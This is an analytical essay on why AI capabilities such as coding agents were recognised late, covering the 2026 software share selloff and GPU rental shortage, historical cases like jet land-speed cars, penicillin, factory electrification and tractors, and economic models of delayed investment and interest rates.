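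Individual reports from that winter are much more dramatic. Cherny said that in 30 days he had added 40,000 lines to Claude Code and removed 38,000, all written by the agent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and many of the changes may have been small. Another programmer described asking the same model to restore a user's session after a lost connection. The model couldn't design a working solution, and when given one, it left out the essential step.

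Revenue figures are less open to wishful thinking. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, puts it at $9 billion at the end of the year and over $25 billion about three months later in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). It grew by 20 per cent a month during 2025 and by about 40 per cent a month in early 2026. Not all of the growth came from programmers, but the acceleration is consistent with a threshold around December.

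Claude Code's revenue doesn't fit the claim that agents were useless until then. Anthropic said that the product alone had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion by November 2025, and companies don't usually spend that much on something that barely works. For simpler jobs, or more patient users, agents had evidently become useful months earlier.

Karpathy's February statement therefore seems closer to the truth for difficult work, and his December one describes what came next, when the models were good enough and their users were suddenly behind. On this reading, leading programmers took weeks to recognise what the models could do. Most companies took longer, though by February 2026 Claude Code was already writing about 4 per cent of the changes submitted to GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

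### The fall in software shares

Investors reacted to agents mainly by selling shares in companies that agents might replace. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15 per cent (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026). The S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 4 per cent that day. By Wednesday, Reuters had counted six losing sessions in a row, which wiped out about $830 billion (*$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*, 2026).

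The six-session fall began on 28 January, two days before the plugins came out, so the plugins can't have been the only cause. They also added little to what the underlying model could do. As with ChatGPT and the DeepSeek app, a product that outsiders could understand seems to have moved investors more than the capability behind it. Programmers had been talking about the change for two months by then, but a tool for reviewing contracts made it obvious that other professions might be next.

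The worst day came ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.5. If agents became usable with that model, investors reacted about as quickly as Microsoft did after ChatGPT, and far more quickly than they did after GPT-3, when most waited two and a half years. If agents became usable with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, investors took nearly a year, which is still much faster than after GPT-3. One reader of the LessWrong post called the model available in February "barely usable", so the later date is fairer for most work.

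The comparison makes investors look somewhat better than they should. By 2026 they could see customers paying for agents, while in 2020 they would have had to imagine a market for text generators. Selling shares is also much easier than financing a data centre. Their reaction was fast but not necessarily accurate, and Reuters reported that investors were already asking whether the selling had gone too far.

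### How demand overtook supply

A coding agent can work for hours on one instruction, rereading files and test results as it goes, and one engineer may run several at once. Second Thoughts estimates that such an engineer can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year.

By the spring of 2026, AI companies were tightening their usage limits or replacing flat subscriptions with charges based on use. Anthropic had the most trouble. Its services failed often, and its efforts to save computing power accidentally made Claude Code less capable at least three times, once for more than a month. By one estimate, OpenAI had contracted for about twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic, but it still had to shut down Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work.

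The price of old chips shows the change most clearly. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and until late 2025 most people in the industry expected its rent to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly rent on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the suppliers it asked had none left.

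The shortage also had causes besides agents. Image and video generators were using more computing power, and soaring memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed or cancelled purchases.

Opinion had been very different in late 2025, when people talked of a bubble and of data centres that nobody would need. The investor Michael Burry had accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips would last. By 1 April 2026, several leading laboratories were saying they feared they had spent too little, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026). Some hadn't expected demand to rise so fast, and others had failed to secure enough chips, electricity or data-centre space.

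So the companies that made the agents had underestimated them too. Chips take so long to arrive that a laboratory that wanted more of its own in the spring had to order them by the previous autumn. Karpathy was still calling the agents' output slop then, and a larger order would have looked reckless.

Shareholders were even slower to see that agents' need for computing power would help the companies that supply it, although they had been quick to believe that agents would hurt software companies. In the spring, SemiAnalysis noted that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and other companies that rent out AI chips were near their lowest level in six to twelve months, even though those companies had sold out and were raising prices.

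### From shortage towards surplus

In May, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. H100 rental prices appear to have kept rising into September, based on several indexes that aren't strictly comparable.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
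| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Cloud rentals (Ornn, a trading platform) |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rentals (Ornn) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions with smaller cloud companies |

The Ornn figures come from *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which contrasts them with Burry's warning. The October figure comes from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also gives a median of $3.53 for advertised prices in the same week. The two measures differ enough that it is unwise to read much into any single month.

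Meanwhile, supply grew through new chips and greater efficiency. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more agent work out of each unit of computing power.

The shortage showed its first clear signs of easing in November. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and its data centres, cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. Average contract rents for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10 per cent that month. For most types of contract this was the first monthly fall on record, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an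 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

SemiAnalysis, which collected those contract prices, attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia's partners and SpaceX were preparing to offer large amounts of capacity on short leases, and new American export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. In about a year, investors had gone from fearing a bubble to fearing a shortage and back again. As they began to worry about a glut, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 11 per cent in one day.

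In early December 2026 the shortage was easing but wasn't over. The rent for another Blackwell chip, the B200, was still 48 per cent higher than in late August. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said prices were falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips, and that large, tightly connected clusters were still getting more expensive. SpaceX rents out chips, so he had an interest in customers believing this, but the company was also looking for chips to rent itself, and wanted only ones that were already running.

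## Late recognition in other technologies

The AI cases mostly fall within about fifteen years, and most involve the same few companies. Older technologies provide some independent evidence of what happens when people start using something they could have used earlier.

### A search through several hundred graphs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He wanted to know whether AI would leap ahead after a temporary ban because chips had kept improving during it. He examined several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of possible jumps and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and production over time.

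Heninger looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. He also required that something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and that better inputs, such as engines or steel, had driven the recovery.

The graph for optical fibre looked most like this, but it failed the first check. Most generations of fibre required one major design change, but the fourth required three at once, so it came late and brought a bigger gain. Alcohol was another candidate, because general industrial methods improved during Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933). Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly got cheaper.

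Only one technology had both an imposed pause and faster growth afterwards.

### Land speed records

The land speed record rose steadily in the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped rising in 1939 as factories turned to war work. John Cobb raised it to 394 miles per hour in 1947, and according to Fuel Curve's *Time Capsule* nobody beat that until 1963. Aircraft makers had developed the jet engine in the meantime, but private buyers could rarely get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

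In 1963 Craig Breedlove, a Californian in his twenties, reached 407 miles per hour in a jet-powered car. Walt and Art Arfons built rival jet cars that reached 413 and then 434 in October 1964 (Michigan Public, 2024). By November 1965 Breedlove had reached 600.6.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. The record rose from 413 to 600.6 miles per hour in about thirteen months, a gain that would have taken about a century at the old pace. No single record was more than ten years ahead of the trend fitted to the whole history, though two of the early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead of trends fitted to separate periods. The increase was very steep and left little time to react, but it came in a series of moderate steps rather than one large jump. This recovery fell slightly short of the prewar trend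 line, and another pause followed.

Heninger thinks it took so long to put a jet engine in a land-speed car partly because the stakes were low. Breedlove's car cost $250,000 and used a surplus engine from a Navy jet, according to *Craig Breedlove sets new land-speed record* (2009). If land speed had mattered to armies or businesses, someone would probably have built a jet car sooner, and the record would have risen more evenly. The rules also discouraged jet cars, because until December 1964 the international motor-sport federation refused to recognise cars whose engines didn't drive their wheels.

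Other results from AI Impacts are consistent with this. Among 16 trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump equal to a hundred years or more of progress at the earlier rate. Among six trends in how well a product did its main job, none did. The samples are small, but we would expect this difference if competition uses up unused potential before much can accumulate. By the same reasoning, a large overhang could build up more easily when few companies cared about AI than it can today.

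### What the search could not find

Heninger searched for pauses imposed from outside, but an opportunity can go unrecognized without any pause. The technology can keep improving as usual in the meantime, so a graph of past results looks normal until somebody takes the opportunity. His near-empty list is therefore good evidence about bans but weak evidence about late recognition.

Two of his explanations for the lack of examples also apply only to bans. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and researchers leave a field they expect to stay restricted. His third explanation, that an input improves more slowly if one of its main customers stops buying it, applies more generally. Racing drivers bought almost no jet engines, so the engines improved without their demand. Gaming chips likewise improved without demand from AI researchers before AlexNet. AI companies now provide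 most of Nvidia's revenue, so chips are less likely to get far ahead of AI again without anyone in the field noticing.

One case that Heninger doesn't discuss did end in a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a newspaper's prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The prize was on hold during the First World War. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in a modified bomber, flying about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean.

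The size of the jump in the transatlantic speed record had more to do with aeroplanes' range than with the wait for the prize. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record until one could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic. Steady progress can therefore produce a jump when a capability is useless below some threshold.

### Penicillin, 1928 to 1943

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when a mould killed bacteria in one of his laboratory dishes, and he published the finding the next year. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, the paper attracted little notice at first. Penicillin's use was delayed partly because few people knew about it and partly because it was unstable and hard to extract from the mould, which gave even those who did know about it reason to doubt that it would make a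 usable drug.

*Microbial Resistance Movements* describes the first recorded penicillin patient, a policeman who was treated in 1941 and died because there wasn't enough of the drug for a full course. That year Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, who were working on penicillin in Britain, went to the United States for help with production. American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make other chemicals. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* points out that Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919, nine years before Fleming discovered penicillin.

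Researchers then found a species of mould that yielded more penicillin, fed it a by-product of corn processing, and used brewers' expertise to grow it in deep tanks. By 1943, according to *What's in a Name?*, there was enough for the Allied forces, about two years after there had been too little for one man.

The wartime effort to develop penicillin involved two American government agencies and over twenty drug companies, according to *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article. Nobody would have paid for that in peacetime for an unproven drug, so the same work probably could not have been finished by the early 1930s. A smaller project started in 1930 might still have saved several years.

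The effect on health was less sudden than the growth in supply. AI Impacts studied syphilis, one of the main diseases treated with penicillin, and found no sudden drop in American cases or deaths equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug worked about as well for patients who took it, but the treatment was much more unpleasant. The result might be different for infections that had no earlier treatment.

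### Factory electrification, 1883 to 1929

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electric motors replaced this system in three stages. From about 1883, manufacturers swapped the steam engine for a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, some began to use one motor for each group of machines. A few then gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts.

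The obvious benefit of electric motors in factories was a small saving on fuel. Running machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of the total. The larger benefit came from rearranging the factory. Without overhead shafts, managers could place machines in the order of the work and use cranes anywhere. By 1901 engineers were reporting 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

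The table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 share from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

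Electricity supplied half of all factory power before it had much visible effect on productivity. Output per hour then rose by 72 per cent in the ten years to 1929, an increase that would have taken about 42 years at the earlier rate of 1.3 per cent a year. This put factories some 32 years ahead of their old trend, but the gain came from a decade of fast growth rather than a sudden jump.

Ignorance explains little of the delay after 1900, because the engineers' reports were public. David and Wright attribute most of it to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing, and to electricity prices, which fell substantially only after 1914–17. Manufacturers then invested heavily in the 1920s and built new single-storey plants designed around unit drive. Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity gains, because wages also rose sharply as mass immigration from Europe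 ended, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently.

Britain started electrifying its factories later than the United States but did it faster, because it could adopt a mature system without repeating the experiments. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

### Tractors, 1917 to 1940

Ford introduced the Fordson, the first commercially successful farm tractor, in 1917. By the early 1920s it made up three-quarters of American tractor sales, but in 1922 only about 6 per cent of farms in the six Corn Belt states had a tractor. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross (2017) argues that most corn farmers had good reason to wait.

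The Fordson tractor sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing it. Tractors of its type could do 77 per cent of the field work for grains such as wheat, but only 38 per cent for crops grown in rows. A corn farmer who bought one still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, while five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor.

International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels. The four main manufacturers built about 960,000 such general-purpose tractors from 1925 to 1940. Tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s and the Corn Belt in the 1930s, so tractor use grew in stages as the machines became suitable for more farms.

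The manufacturers were slower than the farmers to invest in general-purpose tractors, though they knew the market would be large. In 1921 International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the firm's project, and it survived only on money that the president had set aside. Ford had no such project. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, Midwestern farms would have had about a quarter more of them by 1930.

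The claim that tractors spread slowly is disputed. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead treats the switch to tractors as a decision about when to replace existing equipment and concludes that it happened far sooner than historians had generally thought.

### How often jumps happen

Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts investigated, 32 per cent had at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend and equalled a hundred years or more of progress at the previous rate. That is an upper limit for technologies in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that about four of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, would have such a jump. A commenter thought even this might be too high.

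Neither figure measures the chance that late recognition will lead to a jump, and nobody seems to have collected the cases needed to estimate it. Penicillin, electricity and tractors are famous examples, not a random sample. Even if one in five late recognitions led to a jump, three random cases would all lack one about half the time. A technology can also have both a jump and a ramp. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though some of those jumps were uncertain.

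### How AI differs

A trained model is much easier to copy than a tractor or an electric motor, each of which had to be built in a factory. Anyone with the model's files and suitable chips can run another copy the same day. Chips still limit how many copies can run at once, as the shortage of 2026 showed.

A new AI capability also needs only one developer to build it. Electrification and the spread of tractors depended on thousands of owners, each with old equipment to replace, so they were almost bound to be gradual. The best score on an AI test can rise as soon as one laboratory succeeds, like a land speed record or the first Atlantic flight. But the stakes in AI are far higher than in motor racing, so rivals have more reason to look for unused potential.

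Economic use of AI may be closer to electrification. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, suggests asking whether companies can add AI to existing processes or must redesign them, as factory owners did for electric power. Coding agents were unusually easy to add because programmers already worked on computers and had automated tests. David and Wright (1999), who compared electric power with computers, warned against predicting the dates of one transition from those of another.

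## Why companies and investors discounted the returns

By late 2021 several companies had built their own versions of GPT-3, so their researchers evidently thought the technology worked. But the large investments came only after ChatGPT. A company can expect a project to pay off and still have good reasons not to fund it right away.

### The value of waiting

Economists usually explain such delays with the theory of irreversible investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck (1990) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that the rule taught in business schools, to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost, is wrong if a company can't get its money back and could just as well decide next year.

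His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the company misses a year's sales. The company should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

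In AI, the missing information is often whether a method works at all, and a rival may be the one to find out. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, pays $4 billion with a probability of 0.3, and otherwise pays nothing. Investing now is worth

0.3 × $4 billion − $1 billion = $0.2 billion

If a rival is going to try the same thing this year, waiting for its result is worth

0.3 × ($4 billion − $1 billion) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $0.82 billion

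Waiting is worth four times as much as going first because the company avoids losing $1 billion in the 70 per cent of cases where the project fails. The project is worth doing at any probability of success above 25 per cent, but the company should go first only if it is at least 79 per cent confident. A company whose confidence falls between those two figures would spend nothing, just as a sceptic would, so an outsider couldn't tell which of the two it was.

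All this depends on somebody else going first. Suppose two companies face the same choice every year, and let q be the chance that the other one invests this year. If it doesn't, the company that waited still has a project worth $0.2 billion, a year later. Waiting is exactly as good as investing when

0.2 = q × 0.82 + (1 − q) × 0.2 ÷ 1.1

which gives a q of about 0.03. A 3 per cent chance that the rival will move is therefore enough to make waiting worthwhile. If both companies reason this way, it takes about 18 years on average before either invests. With ten companies it takes about 32 years, because each has more rivals to wait for. Once somebody succeeds, all the others want to invest immediately.

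Real companies are less patient and less alike. The deadlock ends sooner if one company has more to gain from going first, as OpenAI arguably did when it bet on scaling because it couldn't match DeepMind's broader research. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) studies two firms that can each investigate a project privately before investing. The firms' combined payoff is highest when they behave differently.

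Waiting also loses its appeal if latecomers earn much less. If a follower could earn only $1.5 billion from a successful project, waiting would be worth

0.3 × ($1.5 billion − $1 billion) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $0.14 billion

and investing now would be the better choice. The switch comes when followers can expect about $1.7 billion. A moderate change in what managers think a latecomer can earn could therefore turn a long wait into a race, even if their view of the technology stays the same.

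*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) finds that when the first firm to invest gains market share and the second learns from the first, either both firms hurry to be first or each tries to outwait the other. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) shows that fear of a rival can eliminate the value of waiting, and that more uncertainty sometimes makes the first firm invest sooner. Google seems to have gone from waiting to racing in December 2022, when ChatGPT's popularity suggested that coming second might be expensive.

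The value of waiting explains the caution of chip manufacturers better than that of AI companies. The theory applies when an investment has a large cost that the company can't recover, and a new chip factory is useful for little besides making chips. But GPT-3 was cheap by Google's standards, and a company with other work for GPT-4's chips could have kept using them. An AI company could also get much of the missing information itself by training small models and extrapolating from their results.

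### When firms learn from each other's decisions

In the example above, the company learns from its rival's result. It can also learn from the rival's decision to invest, which reveals what the rival believes. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models firms that may or may not find an investment opportunity. The more firms that find one, the better the returns are likely to be, but a firm can't see which others have found one until they invest.

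A version with two firms shows how this can go wrong. A project costs $600 million and returns $1 billion in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, which are equally likely. Each firm finds an opportunity 70 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent of the time in bad ones. A firm that finds one is therefore 70 per cent sure that conditions are good, and its expected profit from investing is $100 million. If it knew the other firm had also found one, it would be 84 per cent sure.

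In the model's solution at 10 per cent interest, a firm with an opportunity invests at once with a probability of 77 per cent, which makes investing and waiting equally good for the other firm. If both firms have an opportunity but happen to wait, each sees that the other hasn't invested, and its confidence drops to 58 per cent, just under the 60 per cent it needs. Neither firm ever invests, even though together they had enough evidence to go ahead.

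Chamley and Gale find that when there are many firms, a period of low investment is followed by either a surge or a collapse. Adding more firms only increases the number that wait. According to lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University, once a noticeable share of firms has invested, the rest can infer whether investing is worthwhile and act on it together. If the firms are also very patient, they almost never make a bad investment, but they sometimes miss a good one.

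Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, describe a similar process in three stages. Firms keep to their routines, so what each has learned stays hidden. Eventually the evidence becomes strong enough for some to change course. The others see this and react, which can cause either a crash or a boom.

Both models predict sudden clusters of investment after long quiet periods, without any sudden change in the technology. Both assume that firms learn from what others do and cannot ask them or read their papers. Chamley and Gale also assume that one firm's investment doesn't reduce another's profit. AI companies publish a good deal and compete hard, so their delays should be shorter than the models suggest.

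After GPT-3, several developers seem to have learned from a leader, since they used almost exactly as much compute as OpenAI had. The rush of investment in 2023 is weaker evidence of this kind of learning. Investors may have copied one another, but ChatGPT's popularity was public, so each could have reacted to it independently.

Caplin and Leahy's account fits the fall in software shares in early 2026 fairly well. Programmers had been saying for two months that coding agents had improved, but the selling came in a burst over six trading sessions. But investors might also sell together because they all see the same news at once, so the clustering alone can't show whether these models are the right explanation.

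### Other reasons to hold back

A company can doubt that it will keep the profits from a technology even if it is certain the technology will work. If five companies succeed and share the $4 billion in the example equally, each gets $0.8 billion, less than the project cost. Three rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within six months, for example, which left OpenAI little time to charge for its research.

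Established companies also risk losing revenue from their existing products. Suppose a chatbot would earn $5 billion but take $4 billion from a company's search advertising. A newcomer would gain $5 billion by launching it, while the established company would gain only $1 billion. Once a newcomer launches one, the established company may lose the $4 billion anyway, so having its own chatbot is suddenly worth much more. Google kept LaMDA from the public until ChatGPT appeared, which fits this reasoning, though worries about safety and reputation would have had the same effect.

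Managers decide on most large investments, and their interests differ from the shareholders'. Suppose a manager would receive a $2 million bonus if a project with a 30 per cent chance of success succeeds, and would lose a job worth $2 million if it fails. Approving the project would cost the manager $0.8 million on average, even if shareholders would gain. Grenadier and Wang's *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information* models owners who leave the timing to better-informed managers, and finds that investment is slower as a result. International Harvester's executives may have had similar worries when they voted to stop funding its general-purpose tractor.

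New products also have no sales record. An investor can value a chain of shops by projecting its past revenue forward, but in 2020 nobody had sold text generators on a large scale. Investors could later extrapolate from ChatGPT's user numbers.

Finally, AI had disappointed people before, so those who remembered the earlier promises would naturally have estimated a lower chance of success. In the $1 billion example, lowering the probability from 0.3 to 0.2 is enough to turn an expected gain of $0.2 billion into an expected loss of the same size. Such pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, as it may have been in the decades when, according to Moravec, shrinking budgets kept AI programs on slow machines.

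### How much an ideal planner would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model, offers one way to judge how large the shortfall was. In the model, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More computing power automates more work, which raises output and pays for more computing power.

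In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025 under the default settings. That is 24 per cent of world output, and more than 60 times what the five large cloud companies spent that year on all their long-lived assets. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do most of their work, having it a few years earlier would be worth an enormous amount.

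Colleagues at Epoch AI called this prediction dubious because the returns are very uncertain and the costs very large. In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Nobody could have spent $25 trillion usefully in 2025, since chip factories take years to build.

Epoch AI's researchers then made the planner less certain, with a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent chance that it can do all of them. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second change alone barely affects the result, but both together reduce the initial investment to about 15 per cent of world output.

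Uncertainty lowers the figure because much of the money would be wasted if automation stopped at 30 per cent. The planner is also averse to risk, so it gives a loss of consumption more weight than an equal gain. It can leave some decisions until later because it revises its spending as evidence from larger models rules out some possibilities.

Even the lower figure, about $16 trillion, is roughly 40 times actual spending. GATE leaves out some of the most plausible reasons for the rest of the gap because its planner has no competitors. The planner can find out what a larger model can do only by training one, so it can't save money by watching a competitor train one first, and it faces no risk that competition will destroy its profits. Epoch AI lists the absence of competing firms among GATE's main limitations.

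Potlogea and Ho suggest other possible explanations, including future taxes and regulation, the cost of robots, conformism, and investors seeing an error in the model. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems fair, but the model is much more useful for showing that very large spending could be justified than for estimating the right amount.

### What bond prices imply

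Another approach is to look at what investors' own prices imply. In *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), three economists argued that long-term interest rates should reveal whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.) People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In its simplest form,

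real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so the essay concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. A longer paper by the same economists, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries to support the link between growth and interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, in the paper's account. Fast growth might raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

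In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but within the normal historical range. He took it as evidence that markets did not expect growth of around 30 per cent a year any time soon.

Low real interest rates are good evidence that markets weren't confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they ignored the possibility. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and normal growth is 2 per cent, so that the normal real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were certain that growth would rise to 30 per cent a year after 20 years, the 30-year rate would be above 12 per cent. If they thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of this, the rate would be about 3.3 per cent. The bond would be worth almost nothing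 to people in the boom, so a 10 per cent chance of one lowers its price by about a tenth, which adds only about a third of a percentage point a year to the 30-year rate.

Several economists question whether transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth is not a single thing, so its connection with interest rates is less clear. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with unequal households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

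*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measured how bond yields moved around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on American government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

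Under the standard theory, a fall in yields after the release of a good model would mean that investors had become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. By that reading, an average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, which is an odd response to good news about AI. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron propose instead that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt.

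Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. But their result suggests that bond investors were paying attention to AI, and makes the low rates of 2023 a less reliable sign that markets were discounting it.

### What the spending itself implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from companies' spending. They assume that managers invest just enough to break even, and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the investment. The five large cloud companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to $2,452 billion. The implied rise in productivity is

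(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7 times

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 allows for replacing worn-out equipment over the following three years. In the model, American economic growth is between 5 and 58 percentage points higher in total by 2030, depending on whether further booms of the same size follow. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing so much uncertainty save more. Fairly ordinary interest rates are therefore consistent with large expectations for AI.

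In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, Jessica Wachter said the companies were catching up after a productivity boom that had "essentially already occurred". That would make the spending a delayed response to potential that already existed. But the calculation assumes that managers judged the potential correctly, so it can't show that they did.

### When caution was right

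Even companies that were sure about language models had good reason to wait. If chips were already improving by 49 per cent a year, a company that waited from May 2020 until DeepMind published its 2022 formula could have matched GPT-3 for about a fifth of the original cost, because computing would have been cheaper and the model could have used a better balance of text and parameters.

Waiting did not ruin Google either, which matched OpenAI at the Mathematical Olympiad less than three years after the alarm over ChatGPT. A latecomer with enough money and chips could evidently catch up, which is when waiting makes sense. But the delay gave OpenAI time to build a large business, and a company with fewer resources than Google might not have recovered.

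Once a race begins, the same incentives can produce too much investment. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on the project in the earlier example, and each expects to win the whole $4 billion if it succeeds. Each expects to gain $0.2 billion on average, but together they spend $2 billion for an expected return of $1.2 billion, an average loss of $0.8 billion. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the AI build-out resembles this example, since the five companies are building for overlapping groups of customers. They also mention the optical-fibre boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers wanted. Telecommunications investment in that cycle peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American output. The five companies' spending was equivalent to 1.2 per cent in 2025 and is forecast to reach 2.4 per cent in 2026.

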